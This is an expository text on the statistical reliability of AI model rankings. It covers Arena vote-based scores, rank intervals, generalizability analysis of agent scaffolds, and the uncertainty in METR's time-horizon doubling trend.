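Some leaderboards have no fixed questions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the site now called Arena, where a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models, votes for the better answer, and learns the models' names afterwards. Each model gets a Bradley–Terry score θ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the Rasch equation with an opponent's score in place of an item's difficulty. Arena finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. It then rescales them for display, which doesn't affect the order.

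The relevant sample size is the number of votes. A model that leads another by 0.1 logits wins 52.5% of their contests. With n direct votes between two closely matched models, the standard error of the gap is about 2/√n, so it takes about 1,500 votes to show that this lead is real. Contests with shared opponents also help estimate the gap, but adding more models to the site leaves fewer votes for each one.

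Arena at first computed its confidence intervals by redrawing the votes, a method called the bootstrap. Arena-Rank, the open-source package that now produces its leaderboards, replaced the bootstrap with a formula and added weights to treat models with fewer contests fairly. The formula is much faster, but like the bootstrap, it only describes how the scores would vary with more votes of the same kind. It doesn't cover a change in who votes or what they ask.

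### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. Because they refitted the scores, the changes they report are certain, but a smaller set of votes might have the same effect.

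In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. These are their results for five collections of human votes:

| Collection | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
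| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. MT-bench also includes only six models, and first and second place are usually further apart when there are fewer models.

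The search picks the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and a random redraw would rarely leave them all out together. A result can also be fragile on this test without being statistically uncertain. Suppose two models meet in 10,000 contests and one wins 100 more than the other. This lead is one standard error, and removing 1% of the votes can erase it. With a million contests, removing 1% can erase a lead of 10,000 wins, which is ten standard errors and almost certainly real.

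The share of votes needed to change the leader measures how small the lead is, and collecting more votes doesn't make a small lead larger. The two-vote result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied in that data, not that the rest of the ranking was arbitrary.

Arena's earlier ranking used the endpoints of the confidence intervals and allowed ties. Huang and colleagues found that this ranking was fragile too, since removing a few votes could make a model lose its place as sole leader. On November 14, 2025, LMArena announced its current method, which gives each model a unique "raw rank" based on its score and a "rank spread" from its best to its worst plausible rank. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, the site has logged every change of method since July 2025.

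Two votes could still swap the top two raw ranks. But with a lead that small, the two models' rank spreads would overlap before and after the swap, so a reader could see that they were tied.

### Why score intervals don't give rank intervals

Arena derives the rank spread from each model's separate 95% score interval. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above its own. Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above its own lower limit.

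This rule has no guaranteed coverage, because a rank depends on every model's score. If errors are independent, the probability that the 95% intervals in a table of 12 models are all correct is only 54%. With 45 models, the probability falls to 10%.

For a single pair, however, the rule is too strict. If two scores have independent errors of equal size, a gap of 2.8 standard errors of one score is significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. This extra margin corrects for about nine comparisons per model, so the rule works reasonably well for a table of ten models but is too lenient for much longer tables.

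A sound method starts from the gaps between models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) both use it for models compared by preference. It has three steps:

1. Compute an interval for the gap between every pair of models, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together 95% of the time.
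2. Count one model as better than another only if the interval for their gap excludes zero.
3. Set each model's best rank to 1 plus the number of models that are better, and its worst rank to the total number of models minus the number that are worse.

Whenever all the gap intervals are correct, every ordering counted in step 2 is correct, and so is every rank interval.

Suppose five models have the scores below and every gap has a standard error of 2 points. The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the 5% error rate among the ten pairs of models, so a gap has to exceed 2.81 standard errors, or 5.6 points, to be statistically significant.

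| Model | Score | Better models | Worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | none | C, D, E | 1 to 2 |
| B | 71 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 69 | A | D, E | 2 to 3 |
| D | 62 | A, B, C | none | 4 to 5 |
| E | 60 | A, B, C | none | 4 to 5 |

If the models' errors are independent, Arena's rule requires a gap of 5.5 points here and gives the same ranks. That threshold doesn't change with the number of models, but the simultaneous threshold rises to 6.7 points for 12 models and 8.1 for 45.

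Arena's rule can also be too strict when models answer the same questions. If the five models' errors correlate at 0.5, each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the separate intervals for two models overlap unless their scores differ by more than 7.8 points. The rule would not show that A is better than C or that C is better than D.

One version of the method corrects only for the comparisons that involve a single model. Its intervals are narrower, but they are valid only if the analyst picked that model before seeing the ranking. A claim about whichever model came first requires the simultaneous version.

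Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, applied the less demanding version to 45 models from Arena's votes. For about half of the models, the result was identical to Arena's rank spread, and for the rest it was wider. They also tested it against a plain bootstrap of the ranks in simulations with 10 or 30 models:

| Method | Coverage when no models tie | Coverage when some models tie |
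|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the ranks | 98% | 66% |
| Tests of pairs | 99.9% | 98% |

If four models are equally good, any of the four ranks is correct for each of them, and a correct interval has to include them all. The bootstrap resamples data in which the four models' scores already differ by chance, so the luckiest model keeps ranking near the top and its interval can miss the lower ranks. Intervals based on pairwise tests avoid this problem, but their coverage is above the intended 95%, which makes them somewhat wider than necessary. The extra width seems acceptable because models near the top of a leaderboard are often practically tied.

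### Rankings from incomplete results

In the rankings discussed so far, either every model answered the same questions or the ranking accounted for which opponents each model faced. Many published tables lack results for some models on some tests, so a model's average over its available results depends partly on which tests it took.

Under the Rasch model, a strong system with an ability of 2.0 and a weak one with an ability of −0.5 can get the same score. If the strong system is tested only on items of difficulty 1.0 and the weak one only on items of difficulty −1.5, each has a 73% chance of answering an item correctly.

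Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem with 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 10 items. One simulation had eight cybersecurity products and six types of attack, and a third of the results were missing. One of the weakest products faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by their average gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with their true order. In a separate set of simulations, Kang varied the share of missing results and the range of item difficulties:

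| Missing results | Lowest correlation, simple average | Lowest correlation, two-parameter IRT |
|---|---|---|
| Related to difficulty | 0.24 | 0.993 |
| Missing at random | 0.77 | not reported |

The lowest value came from the most extreme case, with 70% of results missing and difficulties spread over five logits. With complete data, simple averages ranked the systems almost perfectly.

The finding that simple averages fail is convincing because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on having few systems. The evidence that IRT succeeds is weaker because Kang generated the answers from the same two-parameter equation that the IRT analysis then fitted, and acknowledges that this favors IRT. The simulated systems also had no strengths or weaknesses on particular items, and each attempted every item it faced at least 100 times, so a few systems were enough to measure an item's difficulty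 precisely.

Real systems find individual items harder or easier than their ability implies. Suppose this deviation is typically 1 logit and only three systems have attempted each item. The estimate of an item's difficulty then has an error of about 0.6 logits, however many runs there are. The estimated ability of a system tested on three such items has an error of about 0.7 logits. In one of Kang's simulations, ten drugs spanned 3.5 logits, or about 0.4 between neighbors, so errors of this size would often put neighbors in the wrong order.

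Missing AI results are often related to difficulty or age, as on LiveCodeBench. Kang recommends reporting the IRT ranking next to the simple average. With a dozen models, a useful third check is to compare each pair only on the items both attempted, which requires no difficulty estimates. This can produce circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on different sets of items, a sign that the data don't support a single ranking.

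## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the reliability of model rankings

Agent leaderboards have another kind of gap, because many models are tested with only one or two of the available scaffolds. When one model scores higher than another, the reason may be the model, its scaffold, or how well the two work together.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models, scaffolds and benchmarks using the same test software. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models with SeeAct.

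In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used a later version of this leaderboard's data to study how much a ranking would change with different items and scaffolds. The data contain 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Each benchmark has 13 to 34 models but only two or three scaffolds. The same language model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

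### How generalizability theory divides the variation

Generalizability theory comes from educational and psychological testing. It divides the variation in results among its sources, and four of these matter for a ranking of models:

- Models (V_M): some models do better than others across items and scaffolds.
- Model–item (V_MI): a model does better on particular items than its general ability implies.
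- Model–scaffold (V_MS): a model suits particular scaffolds.
- Residual (V_res): everything else, including luck in a single run.

A scaffold that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has an example from customer-service tasks, where all three models got their lowest scores with a scaffold called ReAct, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still came first.

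With J items and S scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MI/J + V_MS/S + V_res/(J × S))

Hardy and colleagues measure ability in logits, which fixes V_res at 3.29, the variance of the logistic distribution. Suppose V_M is 1, V_MI is 1 and V_MS is 0.5. With 50 items and two scaffolds, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 0.77

| Items | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
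|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

Adding unlimited items would remove the model–item and residual terms but leave the model–scaffold term of 0.25. Adding two scaffolds therefore helps more than adding any number of items.

Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured abilities and those that would be measured with unlimited items and scaffolds. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, a ranking with reliability r puts a random pair of models in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π. For a reliability of 0.77, this probability is 84%.

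Someone choosing a product wants to rank fixed model–scaffold systems instead, so differences between scaffolds count as real differences. If the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the item–scaffold variance is 1, the reliability for systems on 50 items is 2/(2 + 5.29/50), or 0.95. The same data can therefore rank systems more reliably than models.

A claim about a model's score, such as whether the model passes a safety threshold, is harder to support than a claim about its rank, because item difficulty and the scaffold's general effect also count as error. With an item variance of 6, the reliability of a model's score in this example is 0.59. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of scores was close to zero on several of them.

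### Results for the nine benchmarks

The table gives the published reliabilities, which are posterior medians. The last column gives reliabilities recalculated from variances that Hardy and colleagues fitted without priors.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Model–scaffold pairs | Fixed systems | Models | Models, unlimited items | Models, without priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.00 |
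| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.87 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.32 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.91 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.85 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.60 |
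| USACO | 307 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.00 |

Rankings of fixed systems had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited items would raise reliability by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web had the least reliable model ranking despite having 300 items, which is consistent with Claude models scoring higher with one of its two scaffolds and OpenAI models scoring higher with the other.

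The model reliabilities seem to describe rankings made with a single scaffold, because the published variances come close to reproducing them only when S is 1. Averaging over two scaffolds would raise the reliability limit with unlimited items from 0.33 to 0.49 on GAIA and from 0.15 to 0.27 on Online Mind2Web. A leaderboard that averages each model's scores over its existing scaffolds may therefore be more reliable than the table suggests.

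Some positions in a ranking are uncertain even when reliability for fixed systems is high. With a reliability of 0.972, about 5% of pairs of systems are in the wrong order. CORE-Bench Hard has 56 systems, which form 1,540 pairs, so about 80 pairs would be in the wrong order, mostly close neighbors.

### What two or three scaffolds can show

Model–scaffold variance can be estimated only when several models run under the same scaffolds. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models form 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran under both scaffolds. The difference between its two results could come from the scaffolds' general effect or from how well they suit that model, and the data cannot separate the two. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models ran under both scaffolds.

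For these two benchmarks, the split between model and model–scaffold variance comes largely from the prior. Without priors, reliability falls from 0.375 to zero on USACO and rises from 0.54 to 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. It also falls to zero on AssistantBench, from 0.18. On the other six benchmarks, removing the priors changes reliability by less than 0.1. Fits without priors often set small variances to exactly zero, so refitting with a different prior would have been a fairer test, but Hardy and colleagues report no such refits.

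Thirteen models ran under both scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools. If the interactions are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.72 to 1.65 times the estimate. That is fairly informative about these two scaffolds, but a third could suit quite different models. The interval also assumes that the 13 models are independent, although some may be the same language model at different reasoning settings.

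Hardy and colleagues also estimated the correlation between model results from two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same items. It was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) for Online Mind2Web and 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is well supported, but the interval for Online Mind2Web is wide enough to include both almost no agreement between scaffolds and a moderate amount.

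The scaffolds' general effect is even less certain, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds from which to estimate it. On AssistantBench, the effect's estimated share of the variance is 18% with priors and zero without them. This effect counts as a real difference when ranking systems, so overestimating it makes the ranking look more reliable than it is. Without priors, the system reliabilities range from 0.82 to 0.99, instead of 0.935 to 0.994. Systems are still easier to rank than models on most benchmarks, but the exact reliabilities depend on the priors.

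The few-shot scaffold for τ-bench probably shouldn't be in the data. Kapoor and colleagues found that its examples included tasks from the benchmark, and they excluded its results. Hardy and colleagues list it among the three scaffolds they analyzed for τ-bench Airline, so some of the scaffold variation on that benchmark may come from leaked tasks.

### Spreading items over more benchmarks

To estimate how models perform across different kinds of tasks, Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together. This adds variation between benchmarks to the formula. These are the estimated standard deviations for the parts that affect rankings:

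| Source of variation | Standard deviation in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Model–benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Model–scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Model–benchmark–scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |
| Model–item | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |

When ability is estimated from one benchmark, a model's strengths on that benchmark distort its estimated general ability, however many items there are. Using nine benchmarks partly cancels these distortions. For the same total number of items, Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, and the chance of ordering a random pair of models correctly would rise from 73% to 83%.

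Spreading items over more benchmarks helps whenever models have any strengths specific to a benchmark, so the direction of this result is secure, but its size is less certain. If both benchmark-related standard deviations were at the lower ends of their intervals, the rise would be from about 0.75 to 0.82, a gain of 0.07. If both were at the upper ends, the rise would be from about 0.30 to 0.69, a gain of 0.39. The published gain is 0.31, and either extreme is unlikely.

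The projection again seems to assume that the same scaffold is used on every benchmark. Using a different scaffold for each benchmark would average out the model–scaffold variation too. Given the same variances, this would raise reliability from about 0.75 to 0.88 without extra runs, provided all models use the same scaffold on any given benchmark.

A joint fit requires the benchmarks to share models or scaffolds. Nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and a general-purpose scaffold appears on eight. The ninth, Online Mind2Web, shares the BrowserUse scaffold with AssistantBench. This overlap is enough to put the models on a common scale, but 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. For those scaffolds, the data can't separate a general effect from one specific to the benchmark.

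Hardy and colleagues tested the joint fit by leaving out one benchmark at a time. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability the most. That benchmark has the most models, and their scores differ widely, so much of the evidence for lasting differences between models comes from it.

When they also left out one model at a time, the models' share of the total variance stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%, which they describe as stable. That range understates the uncertainty, as with the correlations recomputed without one developer. With the jackknife correction for 54 models, the share has a standard error of about a third of its value. This agrees well with the posterior interval for the models' standard deviation, which is a reason to trust that interval.

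The Harbor Index provides a second dataset. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected its 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks and tested nine models, each under two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues used the 61 tasks from the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks each, and found the same advantage from using more benchmarks.

This is weak confirmation. When Hardy and colleagues kept only benchmarks with at least four or five tasks, the reliability fell, possibly because Shi and colleagues had kept only tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. Such a filter leaves few tasks that distinguish between weaker models, and the best system solved only 28%.

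### The test on four outside benchmarks

If the joint fit isolates lasting differences between models, its ranking should predict results on other benchmarks better than a simple average does. Hardy and colleagues compared both rankings with four outside benchmarks. When an outside benchmark shared tasks with a benchmark in their own data, they first removed the latter from their data. The table gives Kendall's tau for each comparison.

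| Outside benchmark | Models | Simple average | Joint fit | 95% interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | −0.56 to 1.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.53 | 0.76 | −0.05 to 0.50 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.00 to 1.23 |

The joint fit did better on all four comparisons, with an average tau of 0.79 compared with 0.46 for the simple average in the main analysis. But six models form only 15 pairs and seven form only 21, and on the three smallest comparisons the improvement comes from three or four pairs that changed order. Every bootstrap interval includes or touches zero, and with so few models the intervals are probably too narrow.

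The improvements in all four comparisons are not independent, because each comparison uses the same ranking and probably many of the same models. In a combined analysis of 52 observations, tau was 0.63 for the joint fit and 0.43 for the simple average, but most of those observations come from several SWE-bench Verified leaderboards that repeat the same models.

Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the treatment of scaffolds caused it. A simple average is distorted because models were tested on different sets of benchmarks, and a statistical model that adjusted only for benchmark difficulty might predict the outside results just as well.

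### A complete comparison of five models and four scaffolds

Running every model under every scaffold avoids most of these difficulties. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks. On the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 with the OpenHands scaffold and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. With a simpler scaffold called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

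Run transcripts suggest reasons for such interactions. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so an agent can wait indefinitely for one that never finishes, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. This rule ended 48 runs by Kimi K3, which often sent incomplete editing commands. Kimi did best on all three benchmarks with openJiuwen, a scaffold that recovers from more kinds of failure.

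The published scores are enough to estimate how reliable the model ranking is on each benchmark. In this calculation, the items are fixed, and luck in single runs counts as part of the model–scaffold variation.

| Benchmark | Models' average scores | Reliability with one scaffold (95% interval) | With four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 57% to 64% | 0.29 (0 to 0.85) | 0.62 |
| ALE-CLI | 46% to 55% | 0.36 (0 to 0.87) | 0.69 |
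| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7% to 54% | 0.86 (0.58 to 0.98) | 0.96 |

Terminal-Bench 4 has the most reliable ranking even though its top two models change places. Two of the five models scored far below the others under every scaffold, which makes most pairs easy to order. With one scaffold, the reliability is 0.86 for all five models but about 0.39 for the best three. Like a correlation between benchmarks, reliability can be much lower among the leading models, which buyers and regulators most want to compare.

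The first two intervals cover almost the whole range because five models provide little information about how much models in general differ. Gringras (2026) had the same problem with safety scores in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. For five models, four ways of running them and four benchmarks, the reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25, with a bootstrap interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that the data can't justify using one combined score to decide whether to deploy a model.

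In that study, the models' differing strengths across benchmarks accounted for 59% of the variation between average scores. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in individual results. Adding safety benchmarks would therefore help more than adding scaffolds, whereas the opposite is true on Online Mind2Web.

### Why estimates of scaffold effects differ

Other studies seem to disagree about how much scaffolds matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold changed one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites changes of almost 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of only 0 to 8 points, and the intervals for all but the largest included zero.

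Part of the disagreement comes from reporting the largest change, which was 48 points on a benchmark of 50 tasks. The largest of many comparisons on so few tasks tends to overstate the typical effect. The scaffolds also differ between studies, and switching between well-developed coding scaffolds should matter less than adding tools that a model lacks.

In a larger study of 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. They conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold. But the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and both gaps describe average effects. A scaffold that helps some models as much as it hurts others has no average effect, but it can still reverse a ranking.

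### Allocating an evaluation budget

The reliability formula also shows how best to divide a fixed number of runs between items and scaffolds. If every model runs every item under every scaffold, the best division makes V_MI/J equal to V_MS/S. In the invented example, the best division of 100 runs per model would be about 14 items and seven scaffolds, which would give a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for 50 items and two scaffolds. Giving each scaffold its own 14 items would raise the reliability to 0.90, because each model would then attempt 98 different items.

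These figures don't account for the extra work of adding a scaffold instead of an item. Someone has to install the scaffold, connect it to every model and check that it works, so a tester might reasonably stop at three or four scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that running all nine benchmarks in full costs over $47,000. They calculate that running about 14 items per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71, enough to order about 82% of pairs correctly if the estimated variances are right.

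Rankings based on fewer items were tested by drawing random items from each benchmark 500 times. With 15 items per benchmark, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the top model was the same in only 83% of draws, and models moved by about four places on average. With 30 items per benchmark, the top model was the same in 99% of draws. As with the KINA subsets, agreement with a ranking based on new items would be lower. Using fewer items works better for roughly separating strong models from weak ones than for choosing a winner.

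All such plans depend on variances that the tester must first estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in use, such as prompts or judges, and then deciding how to allocate the rest of the budget.

For agents, a pilot with five models and four scaffolds gives (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 independent comparisons for estimating the model–scaffold variance. A pilot with 13 models and two scaffolds also gives (13 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 12, but it needs 26 combinations instead of 20. The four-scaffold pilot can also reveal whether one unusual scaffold causes most of the variation. The 13-model pilot would better estimate how much models differ, but many testers can already judge that from existing leaderboards.

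## METR's time-horizon trend, fitted to a few frontier models

To measure how fast AI systems improve, researchers have to compare models released years apart, and usually only the best few from each year matter. The best-known trend fitted this way comes from METR, a research nonprofit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the length of software task a leading model could complete had doubled about every seven months.

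The trend line is fitted to only 12 models, but their time horizons span a 3,300-fold range. GPT-2, the oldest, could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, while o3 could complete tasks that take about 110 minutes. The long-run slope is therefore much better supported than the figure for any single model.

### From human working time to a model's horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them. The 170 tasks in the paper range from one-second decisions, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, to projects of up to 30 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

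P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. A horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes, and models are usually much faster than people.

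METR uses the two-parameter IRT equation, but with the logarithm of human time in place of the item's difficulty and a slope for each model instead of each item. Because the difficulties come from human times, METR can score a new model without data from other models.

As with exam difficulties measured on students, this works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds well overall on METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. But tasks of the same length still differ a lot. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again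 would add little information about two-thirds of those tasks, so only more tasks would make its horizon much more precise.

### The doubling time and its start date

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons against their release dates. The doubling time is how long the fitted horizon takes to double.

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The revised version gives 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53.

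| Version | Tasks | Frontier models | Trend since | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised paper | 170 | 12 | 2019 | 207 (166 to 240) |
| Original tasks, with later models | 170 | 17 | 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) |
| Original tasks, with later models | 170 | some of the 17 | 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | 14, three with old estimates | 2019 | 197 |
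| Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | 11 | 2023 | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | some of the 11 | 2024 | 89 |

The choice of start date affects the estimated trend more than the revisions do. A doubling time of 197 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, 131 days means 6.9-fold, and 89 days means 17-fold. Progress may really have sped up, but a later start date also leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was fitted to only seven models. Choosing the start date after seeing the data can also make an acceleration look larger than it is.

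METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). That is between the two faster estimates from Time Horizon 1.1.

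### What the bootstrap redraws

METR's intervals come from a bootstrap with three levels. The 228-task suite has 79 families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and the bootstrap follows that structure:

1. Draw 79 families at random with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw as many runs as the model made.
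4. Refit the curve to get new horizons, then refit the trend line.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling task families shows how much the result depends on the kinds of work in the suite, and resampling tasks within each family shows the effect of which examples were chosen. Resampling runs accounts for chance variation between attempts at the same task.

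Resampling runs adds little variation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that in 83% of model–task pairs, all runs had the same outcome, so resampling those runs changes nothing. If runs were independent given a task's length, only about 60% of pairs would have the same outcome in every run.

The levels also overlap. Families differ partly because each has only a few tasks, so redrawing families already includes some of the uncertainty from choosing tasks, and the second level counts it again. With three tasks per family and as much variation within families as between them, this makes the standard error slightly conservative, about 8% too large.

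Whether the bootstrap redraws the same tasks for every model matters more. In a note on modeling choices for METR (2026), Alexander Barry describes the bootstrap as running independently for each model. This works for one model's interval but not for the trend's. A redraw with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the trend line up without making it steeper. If the errors in any two models' log horizons have a correlation of 0.8, independent redraws make the slope's interval 2.2 times too wide. Analysts should therefore use the same redrawn tasks for all models. The correlation is probably weaker between GPT-2 and o3, whose horizons depend on different tasks.

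### Redrawing the models

The 12 models stay fixed at all three levels. Kwa and colleagues redrew the models only in a separate check of when a frontier model would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, redraws the models 10,000 times to project METR's trend, but says that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. An interval for the trend in general would need to include uncertainty from both tasks and models. If each alone gave an interval of ±19%, the two together would give about ±27%.

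Redrawing 12 models with replacement handles the newest one badly because, like any other model, it is missing from (11/12)¹², or 35%, of redraws. Suppose 12 models are released seven months apart. The first 11 lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of seven months, and the newest has a horizon four times as long as the line predicts. A fit to all 12 gives a doubling time of 6.5 months, but the 35% of redraws without the newest model give exactly seven months.

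A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% of redraws at each end, so this interval always includes seven months, however far the newest model is above the line. For fewer than 2.5% of redraws to miss every model above the old line, at least four of the 12 models would have to be above it. Redrawing models therefore can't detect an acceleration from one or two releases.

Kwa and colleagues instead compared o3 with the scatter around the long-run line and found it significantly above the line (p = 0.006). This test can detect a single unusual model but can't show whether the next one will be unusual too.

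A new model also has more influence on a short trend. If the same example had only seven models, spaced four months apart on a line with a four-month doubling time, a newest model at four times the line's value would shorten the fitted doubling time to 3.3 months.

Frontier models aren't a random sample, because a model joins the trend only if it beats its predecessors. If OpenAI had never released o3, a somewhat weaker model might have set the next record, but a resample that omits o3 leaves a gap. Resampling whole developers, as some correlation studies do, isn't practical here because the seven models for which METR published both old and new estimates in its January comparison all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

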